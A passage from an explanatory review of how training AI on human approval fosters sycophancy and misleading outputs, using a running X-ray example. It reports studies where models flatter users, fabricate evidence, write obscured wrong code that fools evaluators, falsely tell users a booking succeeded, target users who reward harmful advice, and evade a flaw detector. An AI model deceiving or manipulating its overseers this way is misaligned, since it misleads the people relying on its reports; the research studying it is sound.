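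Another approach is to show the reader the case against the answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, and showed people both arguments side by side. Accuracy rose from 35 to 56 per cent where the ordinary explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87 to 73 per cent where it had been right, because some readers chose the wrong side. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. To support one about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it stated that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. Si and colleagues compare this format to a single round of debate. In the full debate proposal, each side can answer the other, which might have exposed the false ranking.

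Bansal and colleagues tested an interface that also highlighted the evidence for the AI's second choice when its confidence was below a threshold. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but did not make them significantly more accurate. Ma and colleagues used a method that estimates, for each case, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, then adjusts how the interface presents the advice. In their study of 293 participants, people trusted the AI more appropriately than when they saw only its confidence, especially when the AI was wrong, and they made better decisions. A developer could use such methods to get better labels, but if the AI is scored on how often people accept its answers, every wrong answer that the methods help a person reject would still lower its score.

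In the study by Si and colleagues, Wikipedia passages protected readers from ChatGPT's errors better than its explanations did. On claims where ChatGPT was wrong, readers who had only the passages were right 54 per cent of the time, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for readers who had only an explanation. Readers who had both took 2.7 minutes and were right 43 per cent of the time on those claims. They seem to have done worse than those who had only the passages, even though they took the time to read the same evidence, but the groups were small, so the difference is uncertain.

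Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis. Clinicians know more about their task than the participants did, which should make some errors obvious to them. The researchers mention a healthcare model whose explanations led medical experts to suspect that it had learned a false pattern, in which a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Those explanations showed how the model treated asthma in general, so an expert who looked once could spot an error affecting many patients. A report on a single X-ray gives a clinician much less information for spotting errors.

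Expertise may also change how people regard advice they believe comes from an AI. Inkpen and colleagues describe a study in which doctors received advice on chest X-rays, all of it written by human experts. Radiologists rated the advice lower when the researchers labelled it as AI-generated, while physicians with less training in reading such images did not. This suggests that radiologists may be harder to persuade, though they could rate advice low and still accept its findings.

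An X-ray report could make checking quick by giving the patch's location on the image and describing what the clinician should see there. If the patch is absent, she can reject the finding in seconds. A sentence about how common pneumonia is in patients of this age, even if true, gives her nothing to check on the image.

### How sure the wording sounds

A model can also sound more or less confident without giving any reasons. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that a language model's answer was correct. Most of the questions were too hard for the participants, so they had to rely largely on the text. In one experiment, the researchers prepared nine versions of the response to each question, all with the same answer. The versions combined three levels of stated confidence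 (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none.

People were more confident in an answer when the model's wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident with no explanation. This was true for multiple-choice and short-answer questions and for all three language models in the study. Different people saw different versions of the same answer, so the study is fairly direct evidence that wording and length can raise confidence without any change in accuracy.

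The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that a person gives a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. This chance was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, which is evidence of little or no difference. Longer text therefore seems to have made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. If a developer converted these judgements into acceptances, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would both rise with length.

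The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, expressing certainty when its probability was high and uncertainty when it was low. With this matched wording, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely and discrimination improved, at least in this simulated selection of responses.

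But it did not give them better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted with a correct one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Doubt can be more useful on a yes-or-no question, because rejecting a wrong finding produces the right label.

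An acceptance score would still penalise a model for expressing honest doubt. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 findings are right. The clinician accepts 84 findings, and 88 of her labels are correct (she accepts 76 right findings and rejects 12 wrong ones). Suppose the model now adds "I am not sure" to 20 findings, 12 of them wrong and 8 right, and this makes her 20 percentage points less likely to accept each one. On average, she rejects 2.4 more wrong findings and 1.6 more right ones. Her labels improve slightly, to 88.8 correct, but the model's score falls from 0.84 to 0.80, so training on that score would teach the model to leave out the warning.

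In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a text's tone affects crowdworkers' judgements even when they are asked specifically about factual errors. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. One group of workers scored the overall quality of the texts, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each text sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

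The workers missed many factual errors, more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, but the workers reported more in the cautious texts. A developer relying on the workers' reports would have concluded that caution made the model less accurate and would have trained the model to be less cautious.

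Some of this may come from other features of the texts. The cautious ones were often shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. They acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. More complex texts contained fewer factual errors, according to the researchers, but the workers' estimates did not vary much with complexity.

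Overall quality scores, which resemble the ratings used in RLHF, reflected factual accuracy even less. In a separate set of 900 texts, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could go in either direction, since people may also perceive a good text as more assertive.

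None of these studies trained a model on the verdicts it collected. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence about the effect of training by comparing existing models. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Since the models also differed in size, data and other training, this comparison can't establish that RLHF was the cause.

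## Agreeing with the confirmer: sycophancy under human feedback

A model can also raise its acceptance rate by changing its answer to suit the confirmer, which is called sycophancy. Suppose the clinician writes "suspected pneumonia" on the X-ray request, and the model receives the request along with the image. If training has rewarded agreement, the model may report pneumonia because she expects it, even when the image suggests otherwise.

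People also call a model deferential when it sounds modest, warm or respectful, but a model's tone can vary separately from its answer. If a clinician thinks a patient has pneumonia, a model that replies "You know this patient better than I do, but I see no pneumonia" sounds deferential while contradicting her, and one that replies "This is definitely pneumonia" sounds assertive while agreeing with her. Training might therefore reward agreement without rewarding modesty, or the reverse.

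### When the favoured answer scores higher

Suppose that, for a group of images, the model estimates a 70 per cent chance that the patient does not have pneumonia. For these images, the clinician accepts a finding of pneumonia 90 per cent of the time and a finding of no pneumonia 55 per cent of the time. If each acceptance earns one point, reporting pneumonia earns 0.90 on average and reporting no pneumonia earns 0.55. The model therefore scores higher by reporting pneumonia, even though it estimates that this answer is wrong 70 per cent of the time.

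Now suppose a colleague with the same leaning labels the images without seeing the model's output, and writes "pneumonia" for 80 per cent of them. Reporting pneumonia then scores 0.80 and reporting no pneumonia 0.20. This kind of sycophancy can therefore arise even when the labeller never sees the output, as long as the model has information about what she tends to say, which it could get from the request form or from patterns in her past labels.

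In this example, the advantage of agreeing with the clinician by reporting pneumonia falls from 60 points to 35 when she sees the output, because a contrary report now changes some of her verdicts. But the model's answer now affects the records too. If her verdicts don't depend on which patients really have pneumonia, 38 per cent of the blind labels are correct. That rises to 52 per cent if the model reports no pneumonia and falls to 34 per cent if it reports pneumonia, so the higher-scoring answer makes the records less accurate.

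The earlier formula for the anchoring weight gives a general rule. Let b be the share of blind labels that give the favoured answer, and suppose that w is the same for both answers. Then the favoured answer is accepted more often by

(1 − w) × (2b − 1)

This is positive whenever b is above one half and w is below 1. Agreement brings the most reward when the confirmer leans strongly and is hard to sway. The misleading trivia questions in the study by Kim and colleagues are a real example of such a lean.

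### Reporting what a human would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond to describe a related problem. The AI chooses plans by predicting what a security camera will show. Some plans might let a robber take the diamond and trick the camera into showing it still in place. To predict that picture, the AI must somehow represent the trick internally. Christiano and colleagues want to add a "reporter" to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

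Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which converts the model's internal information into terms people understand. Training could instead produce a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and answers accordingly. The two agree on the easy cases, so training on those cases can't tell them apart. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they find it worrying enough that even perfect labels would not determine which reporter training produces.

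In the X-ray example, a direct translator would report no pneumonia and a human simulator would report pneumonia. The people who label the diamond videos do not see the reporter's answers. The human simulator is an extreme case of sycophancy, in which a model predicts the labeller so well that it never needs to influence her.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They warn that a system may naturally learn to give answers that people would evaluate as true, rather than honest ones. When people read the answer before evaluating it, these can include answers that persuade them of something they would never have concluded on their own.

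### Agreement in human preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that human ratings encourage agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all tuned with human feedback. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

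To see whether human ratings might encourage sycophancy, the team took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where people had chosen the better response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired responses on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3 per cent of new pairs. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

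Agreeing with a user can be the right response, as when the user states something true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared how often people preferred the more agreeable response with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. In most pairs from the last two sources, the two responses were equally agreeable.

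Much, but not all, of the gap came from claims that deserved agreement. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and minus 2.3 in the five-country data. So the bias depends on who does the rating and what they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding agreement with valid claims may still teach a model to agree more generally.

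Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score responses to 266 common misconceptions. Responses that endorsed the user's misconception scored higher than corrections that gave no explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsements still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

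Crowdworkers who compared responses endorsing a misconception with responses that corrected it and explained why also tended to choose the corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These workers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. The researchers had also made the endorsements convincing by using another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. A worker who chose an endorsement may have shared the misconception or been persuaded by the text, so the experiment tests a mixture of sycophancy and persuasion.

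### How training amplifies a bias in the ratings

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows mathematically how a small bias in human comparisons can become a large change in a model's behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose between a response that agrees and one that corrects the user. A standard reward model sets the difference in reward between the two responses to the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. If the agreeing response wins 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and its reward is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.405.

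The relevant bias is the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response. The paper proves that, if people's choices fit the reward model's formula, agreeing responses receive the higher average reward exactly when this number is positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward. Suppose nine tenths of them win 60 per cent of their comparisons and the rest win 1 per cent. Agreeing responses then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of correcting responses.

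RLHF then makes high-reward responses more probable, much as repeatedly copying accepted reports does. In the idealised solution, it weights each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Sycophancy grows if the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones.

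If the original model agrees with the false belief 40 per cent of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward 0.405 higher, its behaviour changes as follows:

| Optimisation strength β | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 84% |

The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the strongest optimisation in the table would raise this to about 7 per cent.

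When rewards vary, whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier case, where a tenth of the agreeing responses are very bad, very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer because agreeing responses have a lower average reward. With β at 1, agreement rises from 40 to 47 per cent because training drops the bad responses and favours the typical agreeing ones.

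The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models scored them. The responses written to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

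The researchers then had another language model answer each question several times and kept the response with the highest reward. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy increased on questions where agreement earned a higher reward and decreased on those where correction did. This supports the predicted mechanism, but the instructions to support the user may also have made the tone more encouraging. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* acknowledges that some of the reward difference may reflect this style, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of agreement from that of tone.

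Sharma and colleagues' tests of optimisation gave mixed results. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. When the researchers instead used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, both repetition of mistakes and agreement with suggested answers decreased. A reward model can give some sycophantic responses higher scores and still favour accuracy overall.

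### A penalty for agreement, and a change of rater

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. For each question, the penalty is

max(0, (1/β) × log(m1/m0))

where m1 is the original model's average of e^(βr) among agreeing responses and m0 is its average among correcting ones. In the example in the table, the penalty is 0.405 at every β, which cancels the reward difference and keeps agreement at 40 per cent. The paper proves that this is the smallest change to the RLHF result that prevents sycophancy from rising above its original level. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy.

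To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and detect whether a response endorses them. In the X-ray case, a hospital that knew which suspicions of pneumonia were wrong could simply score the model against that information. The penalty is more useful if training with it on known misconceptions also reduces sycophancy on other questions. It doesn't remove any sycophancy the original model already had.

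Changing the rater might reduce the bias at its source. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the responses, because she may prefer the response that matches her own belief. If this is right, the finding should be confirmed by a different clinician from the one who wrote "suspected pneumonia", though this would help only if the second clinician did not also lean toward pneumonia.

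### Sycophancy from sources other than human ratings

If human ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear or grow sharply when preference training starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small language models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training, including pre-training on large amounts of text, supervised training on example conversations, and training on preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference training were at least 92 per cent of their scores after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

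Human ratings may still have influenced the earlier stages, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. They also found that, in all three models' preference data, the preferred responses matched an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families. Even before any training on conversations or preferences, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" moved the models toward B. These early models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong.

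The models' tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objected came mostly from later training. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the early models that could be tested largely kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often. In one family, the tendency was already strong after supervised training and preference training reduced it, while in another it increased at every stage. When the user objected by naming another option, the later models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Most switched almost as often when they had strongly favoured their own answer, but one version of Qwen2.5 switched only about a quarter of the time in those cases.

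A developer can also introduce sycophancy without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from another language model. Scoring instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. Across 14 existing models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points with no further training. A model's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about how its developer scored it.

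### Warmth can change the answers too

Training a model to adopt a deferential tone can change its answers, even though the tone itself need not. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 responses from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five language models on the rewritten text and tested them on questions with known answers. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 8.6 points higher on medical questions, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

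Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also lost little general ability on standard tests. No rater rewarded them for agreeing. The researchers suggest that warmth conflicts with honesty in human conversation too, since people soften the truth to preserve relationships. If clinicians preferred warm reports, training on the reports they accept might similarly increase errors that nobody meant to reward.

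Cheng and colleagues study *social sycophancy*, in which a model protects the image users want to have of themselves. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, includes tests of whether a model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, and accepts the assumptions behind a question. Yang and colleagues found that validation and indirectness rose sharply with supervised training in the models they examined, while acceptance of the user's assumptions was already common after pre-training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng's team found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets.

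Users seem to like sycophantic models when they talk to them about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed personal conflicts with sycophantic models became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these models as better and more trustworthy than less sycophantic ones, and were more willing to use them again. They called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair" about as often as the others. A person who mistakes agreement for an independent opinion has little reason to discount it when she rates the response.

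### When to argue and when to agree

The model can agree with the clinician and sound confident when it gives the answer she favours. But if its best estimate differs from her view, it could either argue confidently for its own finding or repeat hers. Which one earns more acceptances depends on how strongly she favours her answer and how much good wording can persuade her.

The table uses an assumed anchoring weight of 0.50 for an ordinary report. The last column gives the weight at which a persuasive report of "no pneumonia" would be accepted as often as an ordinary report of "pneumonia".

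| Blind labels that say "pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" accepted | "No pneumonia" accepted | Weight needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 0.88 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 52.5% | 0.97 |

A moderately persuasive report can offset confirmers' weak lean toward the opposite finding, but when the lean is strong, a report that contradicts it would have to convince almost everyone, so agreeing is the easier way to earn acceptance. If the model can argue equally well for either finding, the one confirmers favour is always more likely to be accepted.

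Studies of confident wording, such as the one by Steyvers and colleagues, mostly concern people who leaned only weakly toward an answer. A clinician who is already sure of pneumonia might react differently to an assertive contradiction. In that case, a respectful tone might get more correct findings accepted, provided it did not make the model sound unsure. But none of these studies tested tone on people who had just stated the opposite view.

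## Experiments that train a model on approval or belief change

Several research teams have tested whether training a model on people's verdicts makes it write more of what those people accept. They used either approval or a change in someone's belief as the reward. The studies of explanations and confident wording measured only how people respond to text.

### More approval without more accuracy

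*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to the X-ray case. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a second model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

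The team trained the reading model in two separate runs with different reward models. One reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of question, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people usually judge a program by writing two or three simple tests. The test-based reward later had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between human evaluators.

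People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
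|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. If it is treated as constant, the first two columns of figures show that almost all of the gain in approval came from evaluators accepting more wrong outputs. Accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and errors, while accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers errors. Out of every 100 outputs, then, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones after training with the first reward model. They accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one with the second, and about 14 more wrong ones and no more right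 ones with the programs.

The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading answers, and spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds against 540). Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the run, made more errors after training, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues had also dropped applicants who blindly agreed with the model during practice. Less carefully chosen raters might have accepted even more wrong answers.

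Reinforcement learning could in principle make outputs misleading whatever the reward. To check this, the team ran the same training with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the misleading outputs. In the reading task, though, the new reward depended only on which option the model chose, so training did nothing to improve its arguments. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. An X-ray model scored only on whether its finding matched a blind label might likewise become accurate without learning to explain its findings.

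It is unclear how much the reading model could have improved. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, plus the chosen answer and argument for the first reward model, but doesn't mention the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The list may be abbreviated, since some outputs quoted the passage and the run rewarded for correctness did become more accurate. The programming result doesn't depend on this.

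### How the outputs changed

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, it argued for one option throughout. It invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards the evidence fitted the answer better and the errors in reasoning were subtler. In Kim and colleagues' and Si and colleagues' studies of explanations, contradictions were one of the main ways readers recognised a wrong answer. Here, training removed many of the contradictions without correcting the wrong answers.

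The programs became harder to read after training. Wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled branching, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which many of these programs passed. The programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full test set, but its clear layout let evaluators find the mistake easily. The one written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

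In this training, the reward came from two automatic tests, not from people approving programs. The model still became better at getting people to accept wrong programs, because the tests missed the same errors that people missed.

Wen and colleagues also tried to identify wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. A developer who tests a detector only on models deliberately trained to produce flawed work could therefore overestimate how well it works.

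### Rewarding a change in belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) explicitly rewarded persuasion in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used an existing dataset of 1,221 games based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. In each game, a language model playing the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade another language model, playing a juror, to convict the defendant. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

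The team trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 10 per cent, the average rise went from 49 points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one to 86 for both, out of a possible 90. Fabricated claims, meaning claims the evidence list didn't support, rose from about one per game to more than six. The models fabricated less against a juror who started at 50 per cent. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller and a nutritionist, two roles they had not trained on.

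A separate model both played the juror and counted these fabrications, so the exact numbers depend on how well it reads an argument. Counting them is easier here than in open debate because the model can compare each claim with a short, fixed list of evidence.

Wei and colleagues classified 31 of the prosecutor's tactics as acceptable and 11 as unacceptable, and analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for case difficulty, model and prompt. The tactics most strongly associated with a large shift in the juror's belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its mind, but also several acceptable ones, such as appeals to logic. These are correlations, but they suggest that a prosecutor could have won many games without inventing anything. The reward did not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable tactics.

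The researchers also asked the trained models whether the fabricated claims were true. Later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications, and both made more mistakes when answering as prosecutor. Some fabrication therefore probably came from failing to tell invented claims from real evidence, rather than from anything like a decision to deceive.

When the researchers listed the forbidden tactics in the prompt, or first trained the models on clean games, the models used fewer unacceptable tactics at first but soon returned to them under the same reward. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable tactic had a more lasting effect. After 200 steps, this cut the number of such tactics per game by 57 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger one. The reductions rose to 72 and 61 per cent when the researchers first trained the models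 on clean games written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

Most of that reduction came from coercive tactics, while distortion, the category that includes fabrication, fell less. The penalised models also gained far less persuasive power than the others. A third approach trained the models to recognise fabricated claims. They became almost perfect at this, but their behaviour barely changed. Similarly, an X-ray model might identify an unsupported sentence in a test and still write one in a report.

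The penalty on unacceptable tactics and the one proposed for sycophancy both depend on knowing which claims are false. In the Old Bailey games, the evidence list shows which ones are, but there is no such list for an X-ray.

The prosecutor also had to argue for conviction even when the case was weak. An X-ray model normally chooses its finding, so it can gain acceptance honestly by choosing the right one. A model forced to defend one side can't do that, so this setup probably produces more fabrication than training on confirmed labels would.

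### Users who can't see the error

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) let a small Llama 3 model decide what to say and repeatedly updated it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was telling users that the booking had succeeded or talking them out of the trip.

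The team then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped falsely reporting success, but it talked users out of booking more often, which the filter was worse at catching. Similarly, a hospital that filtered out reports with plainly false statements might be left with reports that mislead through what they emphasize.

In a second setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when that minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Adding safety examples improved those scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples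 made up three quarters of the training data.

An X-ray model that can identify which clinician will confirm its report could in principle write plainly for a careful reader and persuasively for one who accepts almost anything. This would hardly change the hospital's average acceptance rate. Paid raters are less exposed to such tailoring because a model usually has no information about the individual rater.

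When Williams and colleagues had the therapist model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer checking that reasoning for a plan to win approval would usually find none. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real people.

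### Persuasion training and false claims

The largest experiments on real people's beliefs are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to chatbots that argued for an assigned position, and measured how far participants' agreement with that position moved on a 100-point scale. The team used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model to predict belief change. A chatbot then drafted 12 or more replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

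With two open Llama models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, the gain in persuasion averaged only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are too similar to offer much choice.

They also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The models' persuasiveness rose by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and their share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points. The argument about copying accepted reports implies that persuasiveness should have increased, so this result counts against expecting copying to work quickly. One round is a weak test, however, since the first round in the earlier X-ray example raised the share of persuasive reports only from 50 to 55 per cent. The most persuasive conversations may also have been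 those with the most persuadable people, in which case a model could learn little from the text.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and chatbots that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong, which suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims.

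In the Old Bailey results, by contrast, fabrication went with larger shifts in belief. One possible reason is that the prosecutor had a short list of true facts and, once it had used them, could add claims only by inventing them. A chatbot discussing immigration or housing has plenty of real facts to draw on. An X-ray report is more like the trial, because a single image supports only a few true observations and a model rewarded for length would soon run out of them.

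Ordinary commercial training may involve a similar trade-off. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so this comparison can't show that training on human approval caused these differences.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

A more hopeful view is that training for persuasion should also improve accuracy, because a model can defend a right answer with real evidence and has more difficulty defending a wrong one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, report figures that help test this. People took a quiz of ten two-option questions, and were paid for correct answers, while chatting with a persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the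 persuader to argue for the right or the wrong option. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person paid to succeed.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

By the earlier formula, Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. Its anchoring weight was about 0.41 for right answers (12.2 points out of a possible 29.8) and 0.22 for wrong ones (15.1 out of 70.2). In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the weights were about 0.34 and 0.23.

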